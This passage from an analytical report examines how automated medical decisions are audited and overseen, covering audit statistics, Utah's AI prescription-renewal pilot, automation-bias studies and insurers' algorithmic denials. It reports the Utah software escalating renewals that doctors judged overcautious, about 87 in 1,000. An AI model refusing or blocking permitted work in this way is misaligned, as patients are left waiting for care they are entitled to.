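Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software has cleared, much as the Inspector General's reviewers sampled insurers' denials. The audit should mix these images, unlabelled, into the radiologists' ordinary work to reduce automation bias. Nash and colleagues also say that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays may lose confidence in recognising them, and this mixing would help with that too.

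A random audit cannot catch errors that the auditor also misses. A screening programme can find some of them by matching cleared mammograms against later cancer diagnoses and re-reading the earlier images. Not every match is a mistake, because some of the cancers will have grown since the screening. The main drawback is the delay. If results take two years, the programme may no longer be using the same software.

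Seeded test cases are quicker. The hospital slips images with known cancers, or laboratory samples with known contamination, into the normal flow and counts how many the software clears. This is efficient for studying rare conditions. In the Spanish trial, about 8 in 1,000 women had a known cancer, so it would take roughly 37,000 ordinary mammograms to provide as many cancers as 300 seeded cases. But somebody must already have diagnosed the seeded cases, so they may be easier to detect than the cases that are normally missed. The *ClinGuard* test described earlier had the same limit, because it inserted faults that its rules already covered.

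### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor reviews 250 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is therefore about 1.2%. When *n* reviews find no errors, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 1,000 such reviews would lower it to about 0.3%.

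| Approvals reviewed, no errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Wrong approvals this would mean per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The real rate may be far lower than these limits, but the audit can't show this. That matters wherever an institution reduces human review after a fixed number of cases, as Utah does in its trial of AI prescription renewals.

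The imaging results show how easily a small audit can find no errors even when some exist. At the British rate of 1 significant miss in 400, an audit of 250 cleared X-rays has a 54% chance of finding none. At the Spanish rate of 1 cancer in 1,800, even an audit of 1,000 has a 58% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the Spanish programme would need to re-read about 5,400 cleared mammograms, more than a quarter of the total. These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, 1,000 reviews are equivalent to about 800 perfect ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after an audit that finds none rises to nearly 0.4%.

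Severe errors are even harder to detect by audit, because they are usually a small fraction of all errors. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes a death. An audit of 1,000 renewals has a 90% chance of finding no such case, yet a service that approves 200,000 a year would cause about 20 deaths. Since nobody is likely to review the 30,000 renewals needed to rule out that death rate, it makes more sense to exclude drugs that can kill quickly from automatic approval. Seeded cases can then test whether the software recognises those drugs.

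Software updates make the problem worse. If a developer releases a new version every three months and a clinic audits 250 approvals of each, four clean audits add up to 1,000 cases, but only 250 of them concern the current version, so the limit for that version is 1.2%, not 0.3%. The clinic can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on stored cases. If it clears 12,000 that the old version also cleared and 300 that the old one escalated, a human needs to read only those 300 to find any additional wrong approvals in the stored set.

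Testing software on stored cases can't show how it will perform when the patients or equipment change. Such changes can make software less accurate even if nobody has updated it, so a clean audit goes out of date. A small audit every week is more useful than a large one at launch, as long as the clinic doesn't treat several years of clean results as evidence about one unchanging system.

### Keeping results open to review

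An audit protects future patients more than the one whose result was wrong. Brown and Yamoah argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) that no automated diagnosis should be "final and unreviewable". They want every system to let a patient or clinician ask a human to check the result before anyone acts on it, and they want hospitals to verify that a system allows this before buying it.

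Brown and Yamoah base their argument on sub-Saharan Africa, where some systems already work without a clinician. In Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places with no trained reader. Brown and Yamoah write that patients aren't told that AI has analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home untreated and may infect others. In Ghana, phone chatbots assess people's symptoms, and some users rely mainly on that advice to decide whether to see a doctor. Brown and Yamoah argue that better accuracy won't solve this, because the patient still couldn't find out how the decision was made or challenge it.

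They present their principles as hypotheses for others to test, and they are slightly ambiguous about review. At one point they call for mandatory human review of autonomous results, but in their detailed proposal they ask only for review on request. Autonomous reporting is compatible with review on request but would end if review were mandatory. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow for Britain with review on request. Software would report normal X-rays on its own, each report would be labelled as written by AI, and the treating clinician could ask a radiologist to review it.

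Review on request takes few resources and seems clearly worth having, but it works best for people who already suspect a mistake. A smoker with a persistent cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray, and his doctor has good reason to question the report. A woman with a missed cancer and no symptoms has no such reason to question her result, so a right to review cannot replace an audit.

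The principle is hardest to apply, and matters most, in places like a Tanzanian clinic that uses the software because it has no radiologist. If every result had to wait for a radiologist, many patients might get no reading at all. The clinic could instead send disputed X-rays to a reader elsewhere. It could also offer a sputum test to anyone still coughing two weeks after a clear result, so that patients don't have to know about the software to get a second check.

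## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

The lisinopril example closely resembles a trial in Utah, where a company called Doctronic has processed prescription renewals with AI since January 2026. Doctors still check the AI's recommendations, but the state plans to phase out this review for most renewals.

State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive such rules so that a company can test a product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says the state granted this waiver because slow renewals cause patients to miss doses and handling renewals takes up clinicians' time.

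### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the signed version despite its title, sets out the procedure. The patient proves who he is and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or its label. The software then queries Surescripts, a national prescription database, to check for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, any side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4.

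The list has about 190 common drugs, including lisinopril. It excludes controlled substances and injections, and the software can't start a new drug or change a dose. A patient can renew a prescription only a limited number of times before having to see a clinician in person or by video. Under the agreement, that number depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

The software must escalate a request to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. It must also escalate if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also send it to a doctor. These doctors work with Doctronic, not with the patient's own clinic.

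This is mostly an approve-or-escalate design, but the software can turn people away. If it can't confirm a patient's identity or read the label, the patient gets a message saying it can't help, with an email address for technical support. No clinician sees the request. Under the agreement, urgent cases are to receive immediate attention, but there is no deadline for other escalations.

### The three phases

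In phase one, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In phase three, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement allots 250 patients to phase one and 1,000 to phase two. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead describes 250 and 1,000 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine categories, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If these are the groups, phase one would need at least 2,250 reviewed requests. Counting by group is better because success with allergy tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. Even so, 250 reviews without an error would still leave a possible error rate of up to about 1.2% in each group, the limit given earlier.

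To move on, Doctronic must show consistent safety as well as reach the required number, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). But the agreement sets no pass mark for one of its benchmarks, the rate at which doctors agree with the software, so the state can decide what rate is good enough after it has seen the results.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. It appears to be in that phase still, so the results so far come from software that recommends renewals to a doctor rather than approving them alone.

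### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the other 28% of all cases, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases.

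| What the software did | What the doctor thought | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

In each of the 65 cases, the doctor disagreed with the software's assessment that it had enough information to approve the renewal. That disagreement matters for an approve-or-escalate system, even though the cases aren't all wrong approvals. A doctor who asks for a blood test may renew the drug once she has seen the result.

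The state and the company responded differently to the 87 overcautious escalations. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. More approvals would spare some patients a wait, but Doctronic also has a financial reason to make the change because it charges for each renewal. The change would also make the phase one results partly out of date.

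### How 91% became 97%

Doctronic says that doctors agreed with its software 97% of the time. According to the state's report, as described by Fierce Healthcare, that figure counts every recommended renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. The first doctor approved 91% of the recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and approved about two-thirds of them, leaving about 3% that neither doctor approved.

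Doctors disagree with each other, so one doctor's objection doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But only the renewals that the first doctor objected to got a second review, so that review could only raise the software's score. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 91 renewals that the first one approved.

The size of the increase is also less reassuring than it seems, because random objections would have produced a larger one. If each doctor objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would object to only 0.8% of them, and the software would score 99.2% by this method. In Utah, both doctors withheld approval in about 3% of cases, nearly four times as many. This suggests that many of the objections reflected real problems, although the second doctor may also have been influenced by knowing that a colleague had objected.

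A fairer test would have two doctors independently review the same random sample of requests. The state could then compare how often the software disagrees with a doctor with how often the doctors disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies in the programme to publish this comparison.

Even that would measure only agreement, and the American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June letter to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the software misses important problems and whether it wrongly approves or denies renewals. It opposes any move to autonomous renewal until that evidence exists.

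### The October figures

Nonalgorithmic summarises data that Doctronic reported to the state and that the broadcaster KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about safety.

The summary doesn't define "completed". It probably doesn't mean "recommended for renewal", because 600 is only 26% of 2,317, whereas the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. Every case in those earlier results was either a recommendation or an escalation, with no category for people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. The 72% may therefore cover only requests that reached a decision.

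On that reading, more than 1,700 requests ended in some other way. Some probably went to a doctor, and others may never have been followed up. The difference matters to a patient who is about to run out of tablets, and a pilot meant to prevent missed doses should report how many requests had each outcome.

If the doctors reviewed only completed renewals, 13 out of fewer than 600 is an error rate of more than 2%. In phase one, doctors should have stopped these renewals before they reached a pharmacy. In phase three, reviewers who sampled 5–10% of renewals would probably have seen only one of the 13, after the prescription had gone out.

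Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is encouraging but is mostly evidence about the software and the doctor together. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, noted that an outside security test had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The state still thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

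### What the software can't see

Suppose the man with high potassium asks Doctronic to renew his lisinopril. Surescripts shows that he takes the drug but doesn't show his last blood test result. High potassium often causes no symptoms, so he may honestly report nothing wrong. Unless he knows the result and mentions it, nothing would prompt the software to escalate his request.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made this argument in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. They note that the public documents don't show that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes, and write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

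Missing data can also make agreement rates look better than they should. Suppose 1,000 people ask for lisinopril and 20 of them have high potassium, but only five feel ill and say so. The software escalates those five and approves the other 15. A doctor who reads only what the software collected will find nothing wrong with the 15. She and the software could agree on every case and still miss three-quarters of the dangerous ones.

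The argument is weaker for missing test results, because software can detect that a result is missing and escalate the case. Doctronic's system already does this to some extent, since the need for new laboratory work was one of its reasons for escalating cases. It can't do the same when nothing indicates that a fact is missing, such as when a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease.

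The state accepts much of this criticism. In a May memorandum on health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed what a full record would add, including test results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital notes. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommended against requiring access to the record. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and would ask for a reason if they declined.

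The office mainly argues that many prescribers already work with as little information. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and telehealth doctors usually lack a patient's earlier records. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. Going without a drug can also be deadly, as the research on lapsed prescriptions showed.

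The comparison with pharmacists is fairly weak, because an emergency refill is a stopgap and Doctronic can renew the same drug repeatedly. The access argument is stronger, but it depends on who uses the service. The pilot could prevent a lot of harm if most users would otherwise have gone without their drugs, but if most could have asked their own doctor, it mainly saves them time and may lead them to miss a check-up. The office admits that it doesn't know how users differ from other patients, and in its earlier update it reported no robust evidence of benefit.

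The memorandum's least convincing claim is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results before the software can renew certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test before it can renew the diuretic chlorthalidone. All of these drugs were on the list, although Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the pilot excluded drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring.

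The proposed rules are good because they treat a missing test result as a reason not to renew. It's hard to see why they should apply to only a few drugs. Patients taking lisinopril also need blood tests, as do those taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list. Extending the rule would send more patients to a doctor, so the state would have to decide how old a test can be and still count.

### The call to suspend the pilot

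Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on April 20 for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, and that without this, people could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was reviewing every decision in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* points out that the reply didn't give those reviewers' overall conclusions. The department also told KUER that the law didn't require it to consult the board, which has only an advisory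 role.

The state's answer is reasonable for phase one, but it doesn't deal with the phases in which a doctor checks a renewal too late or not at all. The board compares the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while the state's memorandum describes busy clinics where this often doesn't happen. A study of how well ordinary clinics handle the same kinds of request would help settle the disagreement, but neither side has offered one. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

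Others outside the state government also want a suspension. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, worries that doctors will rubber-stamp the software's conclusions, and it wants records of when they intervene or overrule it. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the state should redesign the pilot. He fears that poor methods could harm patients and still produce data too weak to learn from. The concern about weak data is serious because the state justifies the pilot largely by what it expects to learn.

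Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose work on insurance review appears above, is more favourable. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her March article, in which she considered the safeguards meaningful but found little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's results. The state has since published some data and started an outside review.

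Mello's other concern, that even a correct renewal can mean a missed visit to the doctor, is harder to address. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and they may then find problems unrelated to the drug. Agreement rates can't measure the loss of these visits, because they cover only the decision about the drug.

It is also unclear whether the pilot needs federal permission, since the FDA's exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover advice for patients. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

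### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose the pilot has reached phase three. The software renews the man's lisinopril without knowing about his potassium, and he ends up in hospital.

Under the agreement, the state won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. That doctor's licence is therefore largely not at risk, and this risk is part of what makes a named reviewer valuable in insurance. The protection may not cover a doctor who reviews a renewal in phase one, since she does more than lend her name.

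The man could sue. The agreement preserves his legal remedies and makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating its service. The company also has malpractice insurance. But Doctronic's terms of service, when the state reviewed them in May, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that the service created no doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renews one drug every month pays $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

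The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap on damages for renewals made under the pilot. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages, denied a doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration. Either Doctronic hadn't made the changes or the article relied on an earlier version of the terms. Nobody knows how a court would treat them. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts haven't worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because few people have brought claims.

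He would also need evidence of what information the software had. Doctronic must log every decision point so that others can review it, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. He might therefore have to sue before he could find out whether he had a valid claim. The state could easily fix this by requiring Doctronic to give each patient a copy of the log for his own renewals.

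### Legion Health and later pilots

Utah has approved a second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The pilot excludes controlled substances and antipsychotics. The software must escalate a request if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Legion's agreement does set pass marks. Doctors must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements), and then on more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail the first test. The state hasn't explained why software that renews blood thinners has no pass mark when software that renews antidepressants does.

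Legion's narrower scope also suits a chatbot better. Whether an antidepressant still works depends largely on what the patient reports, while the safety of a blood-pressure drug may depend on a test result. But a patient may still hide suicidal thoughts, or not mention a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky.

The state's programme grew again in October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined. The new projects cover acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In the acne pilot, AI can issue a patient's first prescription, but doctors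 must review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*).

Doctronic has held talks with regulators in Arizona and is looking at Wyoming. Texas and Wyoming already waive some rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, ABC News reports.

Mello warned early on about "scope creep", in which an AI system approved for one use spreads to others with less scrutiny. In January, Utah presented the ban on new prescriptions as one of Doctronic's safeguards, and nine months later it approved new prescriptions in another pilot. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once its system has proved safe. If these included insulin, both kinds of error would become more dangerous, and the software would need the patient's glucose readings because the right dose depends on them.

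## Whether people really decide the cases passed to them

In Utah, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. They may have checked each one and found nothing wrong, or they may have signed whatever looked plausible. The agreement rate doesn't show which. Researchers get a clearer answer by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

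*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

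| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to hospitals, where software should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and a real patient depends on the answer.

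Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups saw the same advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably about 28 points.

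Both experiments compared wrong advice with correct advice, so some of the difference may come from the lack of correct advice. But wrong advice can also make doctors less accurate than they are with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. Older computer prompts on mammograms also made readers miss cancers they had caught without help, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

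Doctors are much better at rejecting wrong advice when it looks unsupported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions and then showed them an AI system's answers with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. Still, the results are a bad sign for an insurer's reviewer who receives a well-referenced argument for refusal.

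*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which doctors' notes showed no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment with or without the chatbot's help. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment. If the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, the notes would look alike however carefully the doctors had read its assessments.

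### When errors are rare

Good software makes few mistakes, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. Some of the difference may come from people trying harder in a test.

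The rarity of bad requests is a problem for flag-only designs. In the earlier worked example, only 0.65% of the requests that the software cleared were bad, so a clinician reading them would be looking for something about as rare as cancer in a screening programme. Among escalated requests, 19% were bad, so rarity should matter less under an approve-or-escalate design.

A doctor who reviews software's proposals to refuse has to find the wrong ones, and better software makes these rarer. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model seldom makes mistakes. Suppose wrong proposals fall from 10% to 1% of the total, and the share she catches then falls from 70% to 40%. She now misses 0.6 wrong refusals per 100 proposals instead of 3, so patients are better off. But she also catches only 0.4 instead of 7, so most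 of the protection comes from the software.

### When the routine cases disappear

Software that approves easy requests also leaves the clinician with harder work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating the easy parts of a job in industrial control rooms leaves people with the difficult parts and less practice at them. A clinician who sees only escalated renewals could lose confidence in recognising a normal one, as described earlier for radiologists, and start to find something suspicious in every record. She also loses the quick decisions that used to give her a rest between difficult ones.

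This is plausible, but it is supported more by argument than by clinical data, whereas Evans and colleagues measured the effect of rarity in a working hospital. The closest clinical evidence is about a related problem, the loss of skill when AI helps with routine work.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648).

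That is a large fall in a short time, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it. The fall may also reflect inattention rather than lost skill. A doctor used to waiting for the highlight may look less hard when it is switched off, and she might recover within weeks. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the study can't show what happens to trainees who never learn to work without the software. It also doesn't test what happens when routine cases are removed, because these doctors still examined the full range of patients.

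### Cigna's PxDx

How closely a reviewer looks at a case also depends on what her employer will pay for. The insurer Cigna has a list, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors signed the 300,000 denials mentioned earlier this way, over two months and at 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

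Cigna called this description incorrect. It said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. By Cigna's account, software approves the matching claims and doctors review the rest. This approve-or-escalate design protects patients only if the doctors really review the claims they receive.

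The reported costs suggest why people might not really decide these cases. Former executives said it could cost a few hundred dollars to process a denial properly, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it then did. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the denials were profitable only if nobody spent much time on them.

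A slower review doesn't guarantee a better decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to show one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

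nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for stays in nursing facilities. The insurance critic Wendell Potter describes the case that led to a lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

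His estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of the doctors and clinical staff its plan documents promised. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that the tool is only "a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Software that is officially a guide can still control the decision. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If managers applied the goal to averages, staff could still have made exceptions for individual patients, but only by offsetting longer stays with shorter ones. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

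The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has much weaker support. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, when only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As with the Medicare Advantage figures discussed earlier, the reversals are weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged.

### What the courts have decided

Neither case has reached trial, so most of the central claims remain allegations.

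| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial | Journalists reported it from internal documents, and the plaintiffs allege it |
| PxDx denied all six plaintiffs' claims | The judge found that three of the claims never went through PxDx |
| A doctor's sign-off is enough to make a PxDx denial her decision | The judge rejected Cigna's argument at an early stage, assuming the plaintiffs' account was true |
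| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | The plaintiffs allege it and UnitedHealth denies it |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the projection | STAT reported it from internal documents |

The Cigna ruling is the most important so far on sign-offs. The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge held that this promise doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He also held that the alleged conduct would break California's older rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care as unnecessary. If other courts agree, a law that requires a clinician to decide will demand more than a quick signature, even if it sets no minimum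 time. Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Both sides have proposed that Cigna respond to the request for a class action in January 2027 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

In the nH Predict case, the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts proceed. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how it developed the tool, what incentives staff had to follow it and how its internal AI board oversaw it. The order excluded the source code and did not decide whether the plaintiffs are right.

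On 1 September, UnitedHealth won permission to add a defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for plans that promised a human review they didn't get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court had set a deadline of 31 December for the request for a class action and aimed to have the case ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). After the September hearing, both sides were to propose new dates.

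### The critique of the "clinician in the loop"

Regulators often respond to the risks of medical AI by requiring a clinician to approve its output. In *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

In one example, a doctor examines a thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Her safest course may be to agree with the tool even when she thinks it is wrong. A reviewer in that position takes the blame for the tool's mistakes without preventing many of them, and the developer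 has less reason to fix them.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument in The Lancet, calling much of this oversight "symbolic rather than substantive", according to a summary by HIFA (2026), a health-information network. Davy van de Sande and colleagues think oversight can work if the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene, according to Duke Health's summary of their commentary. If the reports are accurate, Cigna's doctors lacked the time, and naviHealth's staff lacked the authority.

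A different criticism is that the human may make the decision worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to it. Consistent with this, the AI alone in the study by Chanda and colleagues was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. Physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study.

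These were multiple-choice questions, which give the AI all the relevant information, so the criticism is less convincing for a doctor at the bedside than for an insurer's reviewer or Doctronic's doctors in Utah, who never examine the patient. An insurer could still justify keeping a human reviewer with the earlier arguments about incentives and accountability. But those arguments don't depend on the reviewer catching mistakes, so an institution that relies on them shouldn't also count the reviewer as a check on the software's accuracy.

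### Ways to strengthen review

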